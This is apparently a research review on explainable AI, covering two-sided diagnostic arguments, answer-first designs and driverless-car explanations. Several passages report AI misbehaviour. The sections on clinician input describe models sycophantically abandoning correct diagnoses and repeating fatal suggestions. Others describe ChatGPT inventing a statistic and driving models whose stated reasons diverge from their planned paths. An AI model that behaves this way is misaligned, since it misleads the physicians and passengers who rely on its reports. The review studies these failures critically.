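| Both sides | "Pneumonia. For: fever, cough, shadow. Against: sudden onset. Pulmonary embolism. For: recent surgery, sore calf, sudden onset. Against: fever." |
| Professional first | The physician enters "pneumonia" and gets the reply, "Pneumonia explains the fever, cough and shadow, but not the sore calf. Consider a pulmonary embolism." |

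*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts a "recommend and defend" design with giving both sides. Everything in the defended recommendation is true, but it omits the calf.

Miller calls the both-sides design evaluative AI. The physician chooses which diagnoses to examine, although the software may shorten the list first. In Miller's example, a tool for skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. For one of them, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software with this design. If the software removes a diagnosis from the list, the physician may not look for it. Spitzer and colleagues suspected that their lists of five diagnoses had this effect on radiologists.

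Miller supports the idea with Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. That result arguably favours software that criticises the physician's own diagnosis over software that neutrally displays all the options.

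### Where the two sides come from

One way to produce both sides is to calculate them. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the diagnosis is right ÷ probability of the finding if it is wrong)

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 40% of patients with an embolism have a sore calf, compared with 5% of similar patients without one. The ratio is 8, so the weight is 2.1. If a fever occurs in 20% of the patients with an embolism and 60% of those without, its weight is −1.1. The total is 1.0, so the two findings together multiply the odds of an embolism by about 2.7.

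This total leaves out how common embolisms are among such patients. If 10% have one, the two findings raise the probability to only 23%. A physician who sees strong evidence for an embolism and weaker evidence against it might reasonably guess a much higher figure. Adding the weights also assumes that the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. If the software used both a sore calf and a swollen calf, it could count much of the same evidence twice.

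A language model can argue both sides without any calculation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave ChatGPT a claim and some Wikipedia passages and asked it to explain first why the claim was true and then why it was false. Arguments written on request like this aren't accounts of how a model reached a prediction, so a reader can judge them only by their evidence.

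The European project ANTIDOTE aimed to learn from doctors' arguments. Agerri, Alonso and colleagues (2023) describe a design with three models in *HiTZ@Antidote*. The first predicts the diagnosis, the second selects arguments from the patient's case and outside sources, and the third presents them to a student clinician, who can ask questions. The project collected 622 questions from Spanish medical exams, for which volunteer doctors had explained why one answer was right and the others were wrong.

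ANTIDOTE's arguments cover several diagnoses but all favour the one the system predicted, so the system is still recommending an answer and defending it. For the woman with the sore calf, it would argue for pneumonia and against an embolism. The exam explanations have the same slant, so a model trained on them gets little training in finding evidence against its own answer. Agerri and colleagues planned to have medical students judge whether the arguments were relevant and sufficient, which would not show whether the arguments help anyone catch a wrong diagnosis.

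*Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a contest between explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME. The software would store facts about each method and about the reader, and treat them as arguments that can attack one another. It would accept any argument that nothing attacks and reject any argument that an accepted one attacks. For example, "Use SHAP, because it covers every input" would lose to "This reader has only a minute." If another argument defeated the one about time, SHAP would be acceptable again.

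The method that best suits the reader wins, so the contest does not test whether the diagnosis is right. The reader sees only the winning explanation and would not learn if another method explained the same prediction differently. Methnani and colleagues illustrated the idea with house prices and had not yet tried it with people.

### Do two-sided arguments help people catch mistakes?

Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence on the predicted price. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. Over-reliance was lower in the second group than in the first (53% versus 74%), but under-reliance was higher (24% versus 18%). Both groups took about 18 minutes.

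That is a worthwhile trade-off when the AI is wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and the effects stayed the same, the two-sided display would make people reject about six more correct predictions per hundred cases, but only two more wrong ones. The AI would have to be wrong in at least a quarter of cases for the gains to match the losses.

A third group saw the evidence on the predicted price without learning which price it was about. They disagreed with 41% of correct predictions, often because they ignored evidence they couldn't interpret. A display that hides the answer therefore still has to make clear what each piece of evidence is about.

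The two-sided evidence could also be wrong. For one house, all of it favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from giving both sides. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. GPT-4o turned SHAP values into sentences for and against, which one group could open with buttons. This group had the worst average score, lower even than the group with no help, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. They spent 52 seconds on each stranger, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation. Only 63% of the group with buttons opened the evidence every time. Le and colleagues showed their evidence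 automatically, which may partly explain their better result.

Si and colleagues tested written arguments most directly. Eighty people judged claims that other people had designed to be hard to check. The table shows how often the judges were correct when ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation gave the right verdict and when it gave the wrong one.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
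|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Arguments for both sides removed the harm from wrong explanations but also lost about half the benefit from right ones. ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims. By these figures, two-sided arguments would have given better results overall only if it had been wrong more than about 40% of the time. Two-sided arguments were also no better than the original passages, though people given the passages took two and a half times as long as those given a one-sided explanation.

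Two-sided arguments can also make a weak case look strong. When ChatGPT had to defend a false claim about a baseball manager, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins, although the passages put him fifth. People most often decided by comparing how convincing the two sides were. Sometimes ChatGPT gave the same verdict both times instead of arguing for the wrong side, which helped readers. A newer model that follows instructions better might do this less often. Le and colleagues describe labels for the strength of each piece of evidence, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour". These could reduce the problem if the weights behind them are sound.

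None of these participants were assessing patients. A physician has knowledge that could expose a weak argument, but may also have less time to read two arguments.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which uses interfaces that make people think before they accept advice. Depending on the design, people had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, and they most helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. But according to Miller's summary, they did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least.

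*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists should see an AI's results before or after making their own judgments. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own judgments. The middle two rows of the table cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

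| | AI shown immediately | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Answering first made the radiologists slightly better at resisting wrong advice and slightly worse at using correct advice. It took no longer, but they rated the AI as less useful. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so the radiologists failed to use much of its good advice.

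Other physicians have been much more willing to revise their decisions. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote a plan for each patient and then saw an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. They left 22% of their plans unchanged for familiar kinds of cases, but only 7.5% for specialist ones. They didn't accept every recommendation. For example, one physician rejected a suggestion to start thyroid medication before a confirmatory test. Most of the shortcomings in their first plans were omissions, and adding a forgotten test is probably easier than admitting that a diagnosis was wrong.

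*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) even found closer agreement with the AI among physicians who made their own diagnosis first. Five junior hormone specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases alone and then reviewed the AI's output. Their final answers correlated with the AI's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for six other physicians who had the AI from the start. Accuracy was similar in the two groups. The order may not have caused the difference in agreement, because the groups were very small, physicians were not assigned to them at random, and three of the six were less experienced residents. The junior specialists also had good reason to defer to the AI, since they were right about only a third of such cases unaided. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a physician who answers first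 will stay independent.

The randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared showing clinicians GPT-4's analysis before and after they gave their own answer, using a chat interface. Clinicians who saw the analysis first scored three points higher, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). They spent about ten and a half minutes on each case, a minute less than the other group, but this difference was not significant either. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, so physicians don't necessarily dislike having to answer first.

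The trial does not show whether two-sided arguments help, because both groups could also see a table of the candidate diagnoses with supporting and conflicting evidence for each. The trial's score for conventional resources came from the first answers of the clinicians who later consulted GPT-4, not from a separate group, so some of their later improvement could have come from looking at the case again.

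Following GPT-4 usually helped in this trial, so we can't tell from its results which order better protects patients when the AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues did include wrong predictions in their skin experiment, and they detected no effect of order on accuracy.

### When the AI sees the physician's answer

Asking the physician to answer first creates another problem if the AI is given that answer. Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis often repeated the clinician's diagnoses. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using simulated clinicians, 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models.

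When the clinician's list of diagnoses omitted the right one, the models became an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. For GPT-4o the drop was 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, all the models did better, by 20.4 points on average, but some of that gain came from copying the list.

The researchers also had the simulated clinician argue with the model. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer in little more than a quarter of cases. A physician therefore can't treat the model's agreement or disagreement in such a chat as strong evidence about the diagnosis.

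One remedy was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure, with words such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". In the three models tested, this recovered most or all of the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of good input. Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Models then repeated 5% of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32%, but this method also discarded about a fifth of the helpful ones.

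Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before telling it what the clinician thinks, at least with models that tend to conform. Software could run the model on the patient's record alone, store the result, and reveal it once the physician has answered, so that neither first answer influences the other. This combination follows from the findings, but none of these experiments tested it with physicians.

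### Which design suits which case?

These experiments did not compare the three designs across routine, disputed and urgent cases, so what follows is inference.

For a routine case, a recommendation with a short reason is probably best, provided that the hospital has measured the AI's error rate on similar patients and found it low. For example, if a young man has a fever, a cough and an obvious shadow on his X-ray, his physician does not need to read the case for an embolism. Based on the figures from Le and colleagues and from Si and colleagues, when the AI is usually right, two-sided arguments would probably cause more wrong decisions than they prevent. The extra reading would also add up over dozens of patients a day. The system could switch to a slower design for the exceptions, when the AI's confidence is low.

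The case of the woman with the sore calf is disputed if her physician suspects pneumonia and a colleague suspects an embolism. The physician should record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's stored analysis, the evidence on both sides and its strength, and the starting probability of each diagnosis. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore, and an extra minute matters little here. The main danger is that the physician will cling to that first diagnosis, as the veterinary radiologists did to theirs. If the physician and the AI still disagree, the interface could suggest a colleague's opinion or a test that would settle the question, such as a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs.

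If the woman's blood pressure suddenly collapses, the physician has no time to compare lists of arguments or type in a diagnosis. The most useful message would name the next action, the main reason for it and any dangerous alternative, such as "Possible pulmonary embolism: recent surgery, sore calf, sudden collapse. Also check for sepsis." Such a brief message would leave the physician little chance to catch a mistake, so a hospital would need strong evidence that the system is accurate in emergencies before relying on it. The evidence for and against the diagnosis could wait until she is stable and the team reviews it.

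## How does a vehicle explain its actions, and how do people on board respond?

Unlike a finding on an X-ray, which stays the same while the physician reads about it, a car's action unfolds over several seconds. The action follows from a plan that depends on what other road users may do. People on board may also want the explanation before the car acts, when some of what it describes has not happened yet.

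Actions can also be harder to judge afterwards than predictions. A later test can often show whether a patient had pneumonia, but if a car slows down for a danger that never appears, people can't tell from the outcome whether slowing was sensible.

### One action, several explanations

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 mph along a street where a parked van hides part of the pavement. The car slows to 20 mph, nobody steps out from behind the van, and the car speeds up again once it has passed.

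| Question | Explanation |
|---|---|
| What is the car doing? | "Slowing to 20 mph." |
| Why? | "Slowing because a parked van is hiding part of the pavement." |
| What if the van had not been there? | "Without the van, the car would have stayed at 30 mph." |
| What if somebody steps out? | "If somebody steps out, the car will stop." |

A passenger can check the first explanation against the speedometer. The second is harder to check, because the passenger can see the van but not whether it made the car slow down. The third is a counterfactual, and checking it requires rerunning the planning software without the van.

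The last one is a claim about the future, and it is too strong. If the brakes act after 0.3 seconds and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the car stops in about 9 metres from 20 mph and about 19 metres from 30 mph. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits them at about 20 mph. If the pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, even the slower car hits them, at about 16 mph.

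Displays in automated cars sometimes show the objects the car has detected and its planned path. Omeiza (2022) pointed out in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that such displays left "why", "why not" and "what if" questions unanswered. Researchers have tried several ways to produce those answers.

### Copying how people describe driving

In an early method, described in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Jinkyu Kim and colleagues had people watch dashcam videos and write down what each car did and why. They then trained one network to control a car from video and a second to write similar sentences. The control network gave more weight to some parts of the image than to others. The researchers trained the second network to focus on the same parts, so that its sentences would be based on what had influenced the control network.

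This only partly succeeds, because knowing that the control network gave weight to the van doesn't show how it used that information. The people who wrote the training sentences were also guessing at another driver's reasons.

Later collections of driving explanations have similar problems, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip company NVIDIA. Some explanations give weak causes, such as sunny weather or wide roads. Others mention events that hadn't happened yet when the car acted, because the annotators had watched the whole clip. In the van example, an annotator who saw a child run out a few seconds after the car slowed might write that it slowed for the child. A model trained on many such sentences could learn to mention pedestrians it can't see.

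### Reading the reason from a decision tree

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) used a more transparent method in *A transparency paradox?* They trained a model made of decision trees to predict a car's action from a description of its surroundings. To explain an action, their software:

1. picks one representative tree and uses it to predict what the car will do
2. compares this prediction with what the car actually did
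3. if the two agree, follows the branches that led to the prediction
4. uses SHAP to score the facts along those branches and keeps the most important ones
5. fits these facts into a template, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane"

If the prediction is wrong, the software falls back on fixed rules and the simulator's record of what was really on the road. A real car has no such record and would have to apply the rules to its own detections, which may be mistaken.

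Anyone can trace how a tree-based model produced its explanation, but separate software drives the car. Even when both select the same action, they may do so based on different factors. In Omeiza's thesis, one such model predicted the right action in 75% of test cases, so the predicted action was fairly often different from the actual one.

A tree is also limited to the facts its developers included. If they recorded parked vehicles but not hidden areas of pavement, the explanation for slowing would be "because van is parked on the left". That is true, but it doesn't mention that the van is dangerous because it hides part of the pavement.

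### Simulating what else could have happened

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues introduced another method, CEMA, in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). When somebody asks why the car slowed down, CEMA rewinds the scene to a moment before the car slowed, then simulates it forward many times, varying how the road users behave. It compares the runs in which the car slows with those in which it doesn't. The method needs a simulator that can predict how the car and other road users are likely to move.

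This comparison gives two kinds of reason. One is the purpose of the action, meaning what the car gained and lost by slowing. The other is the trigger, meaning the behaviour of other road users that best predicts whether the car slows.

In the van example, the purpose might emerge from comparing 1,000 simulated runs in which the car slows with 1,000 in which it doesn't. Suppose somebody steps out from behind the van in 20 runs of each set, and the car hits them in 2 of the 20 when it slows and 15 of the 20 when it doesn't. Driving 50 metres at the lower speed takes about two seconds longer. The software could therefore answer, "Slowing down prevents most collisions with people stepping out and adds about two seconds to the trip." It can give this reason even though nobody stepped out on the real street.

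The answer is only as accurate as the simulator. If no simulated pedestrian ever appears from behind a van, slowing down will seem to waste two seconds for no benefit. The simulated car must also make decisions the same way as the real one, which is difficult to arrange if the real one runs on a large neural network.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in simulated traffic, where they could check that it identified the right causes. People rated its explanations as highly as good ones written by other participants.

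### Writing the reason before planning the path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take in camera images and the car's recent movement, generate a short reason for the next manoeuvre, and then plan a path. The version in *Alpamayo-R1* plans about six seconds ahead.

NVIDIA designed its training examples to avoid the faults it found in earlier collections. Annotators first watch two seconds of video and mark anything that could affect the driving. They then watch the next six seconds, choose what the car did from a list of 15 driving decisions, and write a reason based on what they marked. They have to give the most immediate cause, so if a car is third in line at a red light, they write that it stopped for the car in front. People labelled about a tenth of the data this way, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

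Copying these examples did not guarantee that the model's words matched its planned path. In one case, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added a second training stage, in which the model produced several outputs for each scene and was rewarded for the better ones.

One reward was for the quality of the reasoning. Another AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the one in the training data. A second reward was for agreement between the text and the path. A program converted the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" and "go straight", and worked out from the text what the car was supposed to do. The reward was 1 if the two agreed on both speed and steering, and 0 if they didn't or if the program couldn't interpret the text. A third reward was for safety.

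The table shows results for a small version of the model. The agreement score is the average of the ones and zeros, so 0.62 means the words and path matched in 62% of cases.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement of words and path | Average distance from the human driver's path | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
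| Plus reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows that reading explanations is not enough to judge them. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the explanations improved by almost half on the grading scale but became a worse guide to what the car was about to do.

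The agreement reward fixed much of that problem, but it checks only whether the stated manoeuvre matches the planned path. If the path stops, "stopping for a pedestrian" and "stopping for a red light" get the same reward. The reasoning grade should penalise whichever explanation is false, but neither reward tests whether the stated reason caused the stop.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that generates the path has access to the images and the car's recent movement as well as the written reasoning. It can therefore plan a sensible path without using the reasoning. In the tests described earlier, researchers replaced a driving model's reasoning and the path hardly changed, which shows that this is a real possibility.

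Writing reasons was associated with better driving. In difficult scenes, the planned paths were 12% closer to the human driver's than those of a version trained on paths alone. The path generator could be using the written reasons. Or learning to write them could have trained the shared network to detect more of the scene, in which case the car might drive just as well with the text switched off.

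The van is a hard case for this training scheme. NVIDIA's list includes slowing for road features such as bends, yielding to particular road users, and stopping at signs and lights, but it has no obvious entry for slowing because somebody might be hidden. If the program can't match the text to an entry, the reward is zero, so training could discourage the most accurate explanation.

### The newest versions

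In August 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) gives the model's size as 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) for its language and vision component and another 2 billion for its path generator. The model can name a manoeuvre such as "yield" or "stop" alongside the path and answer typed questions about a scene, according to NVIDIA's introduction for developers. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists uses that include teaching smaller models and labelling data, both done outside the car.

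Alpamayo 2 Edge, the model for use in the car, followed in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that the model has 2 billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path. To save computing power, it writes reasons only when needed and skips them during routine driving.

This is sensible engineering, but it makes the reasoning less useful to passengers. They will probably want an explanation when the car does something unexpected, but the model may have treated that moment as routine. A display could request a reason afterwards, but that text would have played no part in planning the path.

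NVIDIA also built AlpaJudge, a model that scores written reasoning and is calibrated to human judgements. Developers can use its scores as rewards or to select training examples. The earlier results suggest they would still need a separate reward for agreement with the path.

### When the explanation is wrong but the driving is right

In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025), 232 people, many of them students, watched short simulated drives online. Each person saw nine scenes three times. The car drove identically each time, but the explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the three versions were:

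- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control themselves.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
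|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People disliked the wrong explanations, and their confidence in the driving also fell by almost half, although the driving was the same. Confidence fell further when the wrongly described action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

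The effect on confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but the reaction may have been reasonable. A car that announces a cyclist when there is a pedestrian may have misidentified the pedestrian, and the same mistake could matter more at the next crossing. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on the software. A wrong explanation is evidence about the driving if the explanation and the steering use the same detections, but if a separate language model narrates the video, the error is mainly evidence about that model. Passengers usually can't tell which kind of system the car has.

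The effect may be smaller on a real journey, because the participants had nothing to do but watch, and seeing the same scene with three different explanations made the errors stand out. After seeing so many errors, they did not trust autonomous vehicles in general noticeably less, but they felt less able to understand why such vehicles make their decisions.

The experiment also left out the more dangerous case of a convincing explanation for bad driving. The researchers removed three scenes from the analysis because the car drove imperfectly in them, for example by speeding, so the results don't show whether a good explanation would have made people overlook those faults.

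### Would a vaguer explanation be better?

If wrong details undermine confidence, a manufacturer might leave details out. For example, the announcement "vehicle ahead" is correct whether the vehicle is a van or a bus. Omeiza and colleagues tested this approach with 39 people, who each took three drives of about four minutes as passengers in a virtual-reality simulator.

On one drive, the spoken explanations were vague. The car called pedestrians and cyclists "road users" or "vehicles", and announced that it was "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" without mentioning that the sign was a red light. On the other two drives, the explanations were specific and showed when the car had misidentified something. One of 22 explanations was wrong on the first of these drives, and 12 of 24 on the second. For instance, when the car moved off at a green light, it said it was doing so "because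 traffic light is switched off". None of the mistakes affected the driving.

Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7 after each drive. They could also press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
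| Average button presses | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Vague explanations made passengers feel no safer or calmer than specific ones that were nearly always right, and six people found the vague ones unintelligible. But compared with specific explanations that were wrong half the time, vague ones made passengers less anxious and less inclined to take over. So a manufacturer would gain most from vague wording if its car often failed to recognise its surroundings, which is when passengers have the best reason to worry.

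Vague wording can also mislead passengers. One passenger said of the general terms, "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The car's understanding was no better, but the general terms gave the passenger fewer chances to notice a mistake.

The errors may even have made passengers more watchful. On the drive with the most errors, one passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to be sure that the car was making the right decisions. The eye-tracking data offer some support. A researcher had concentrated on the lane ahead and the relevant road users, and on average passengers' gaze was closer to the researcher's on that drive than on the other two. This measure is crude, though, and the three drives followed different routes.

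General wording is defensible when the car's software can't reliably tell which specific word is correct. Suppose it gives a 50% probability to "van", 45% to "lorry" and 5% to "something else". If these probabilities are well calibrated, "van" would be wrong half the time, while "vehicle" should be right at least 95% of the time. A passenger loses nothing important, because the car would brake for either a van or a lorry. The car can still log the specific guess for the engineers who improve the software.

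Leaving out detail is much harder to defend when the detail matters to the person hearing the explanation. A cyclist can move in ways that a parked car can't, and a driver who hears only "traffic sign" doesn't learn whether the light is red or green. Somebody who may have to take control needs to know when the software has trouble identifying things, even if that is unpleasant to hear. Omeiza and colleagues similarly suggest that exposing such errors could help human operators recognise when to step in.

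### Before the action or after it?

The timing of an explanation matters as well as its wording. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du and colleagues at the University of Michigan had 32 people ride in a driving simulator under four conditions, in which the car gave no explanation, explained an action before taking it, explained it afterwards, or explained it first and let the person approve or reject it. Explanations raised trust in the car and preference for it only if they came before the action. They made no difference to anxiety or mental workload.

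This may be because an explanation given beforehand prevents the surprise instead of accounting for it afterwards. One passenger in the study by Omeiza and colleagues wanted explanations a few metres before the car stopped, to show that it was planning to stop.

Speech takes time, however. Saying "Slowing because a parked van is hiding part of the pavement" takes more than four seconds at a normal speaking rate, and a car at 30 mph covers almost 60 metres in that time. If the car starts speaking when it starts braking, it will have slowed down before the sentence ends. It could instead say "Slowing, parked van", which takes just over a second, and give the full reason afterwards to anyone who wants it.

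If the car explains an action earlier, its plan may change before it acts. For example, if the van drives off while the car is approaching, the car no longer needs to slow down, and its explanation becomes false partway through. Software that waits until the plan is certain will make fewer of these mistakes but give people less time to react.

### What passengers ask

All these explanations answer questions that a designer chose in advance. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) let participants ask their own. Seventeen people watched 30-second videos of ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes, supposedly recorded from an autonomous car. They then typed questions to the car, and a researcher secretly wrote the replies.

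The participants asked more than 300 questions. In about a quarter, they were trying to restore their trust after something had gone wrong, for example by asking whether anyone was hurt or whether the car had noted the other driver's licence number. Almost as many were about how the car worked and what it could do in general. In another 18.5%, they challenged its decisions, such as why it had moved forward with a car in front. Each main question led to three or four more on average.

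Few of these questions are about a single prediction. The answer to "Are you able to continue the drive?" depends on the sensors, the brakes and the route, and a SHAP chart for one model can't provide it.

The researchers then tested whether answering such questions helps. They divided 83 people into four groups and showed them videos of crashes and near-crashes. One group got no explanation, a second read a fixed text about each event, a third could ask a language model questions, and a fourth had both the text and the model. Everyone then took a quiz about what had happened.

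The two groups that read the fixed text had a median score of about 65, compared with 57 for people with no explanation and 58 for those who could only ask questions. Adding questions and answers to the text did not significantly raise scores further. The chat didn't help much because people didn't ask about much of what was in the quiz, although 95% of its answers about the events were accurate. In the group that could only ask questions, just 42% of the questions were about the event in the video.

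Many physicians also asked few questions in the trials of medical chats. This suggests that a car should give a short explanation first and then invite questions. The benefit of the fixed text is less impressive than it looks, though, because the researchers drew the text and the quiz from the same expert descriptions, so the text gave people many of the answers.

The language model was also much worse at general questions about autonomous cars, answering 61% correctly in one group and 48% in the other. People asked these questions most often, and the answers were the hardest for them to check against the video. The model was a version of GPT-3, so a current one should do better.

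The experiment also could not test whether the explanations gave the car's real reasons, because there was no autonomous car. The videos came from a study of human drivers, and the language model retold the experts' notes in the first person. When one participant asked why the car had got so close to the vehicle in front, the model answered that its attention had been on communication. The model had attributed a human driver's distraction to the car, yet the answer was plausible enough to serve as an explanation.

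### Do trust and comfort make people safer supervisors?

Most of these studies measured how people felt about the car. A driver who supervises a partly automated car has to notice when it is about to make a mistake, then take over in time.

Trust can weaken a driver's supervision of the vehicle if it leads them to stop watching the road. How people feel about a vehicle can also change when its safety doesn't. For example, wrong explanations lowered people's confidence even though the driving was identical.

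People may not prefer the explanations that help them drive safely. Kaufman and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues in which the car explained what it was doing, why, or both. Drivers were safest when they received both kinds of information but preferred to hear only the reason, so a manufacturer that relied on customer ratings would have chosen a less safe design.

None of the experiments by Kaufman, Omeiza or Molaei and their colleagues let participants take control of the vehicle. Omeiza and colleagues measured only how much participants wanted to, and this desire was not significantly stronger when half the specific explanations were wrong than when one in 22 was. It is also a poor substitute for measuring actual takeovers, because a driver might want to take over but react too late, or might not want to until the car failed to brake.

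Measures of takeover performance include how quickly people respond, how well they steer and brake, and how often they miss a necessary takeover or make an unnecessary one. Omeiza and colleagues summarise two 2019 experiments by Kunze and colleagues that came closer to measuring this performance. In one, an animated heartbeat showing the car's uncertainty helped people match their trust to the car's reliability. It also improved their situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. In the other, a display at the edge of the driver's vision lowered workload and improved takeovers.

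Both displays expressed uncertainty without sentences. Drivers can notice a change in their peripheral vision while watching the road, but they have to listen to a whole sentence to understand it. Speech may still be better at directing attention to a particular place, such as the gap behind a parked van. To test this, researchers would have to compare displays with speech in scenes where the car sometimes fails to slow down and the driver has to brake.

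## What does a remote operator need to be told?

A remote operator typically joins after the car has stopped and knows only what the screen shows, whereas a driver who takes over from a partly automated car was already riding in it. The remote operator has to work out where the car is, why it stopped and what it will do next, then do the same for another car.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

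In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies whether their remote operators only advise vehicles or also drive them. He published the replies, including *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The table summarises all seven.

| Company | What remote operators do | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, check the cabin, suggest paths | Can make a stopped car creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph; used only in training so far |
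| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short way | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | None |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | None |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | None |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | None |

Some critics think the distinction between advising and driving matters less than the companies suggest. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together.

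Vehicles send requests for help with unusual road closures, blocked pick-up areas and objects they can't get past. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed alone, and they usually resolve the situation before an agent responds. The mix of requests changes as the software improves. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026.

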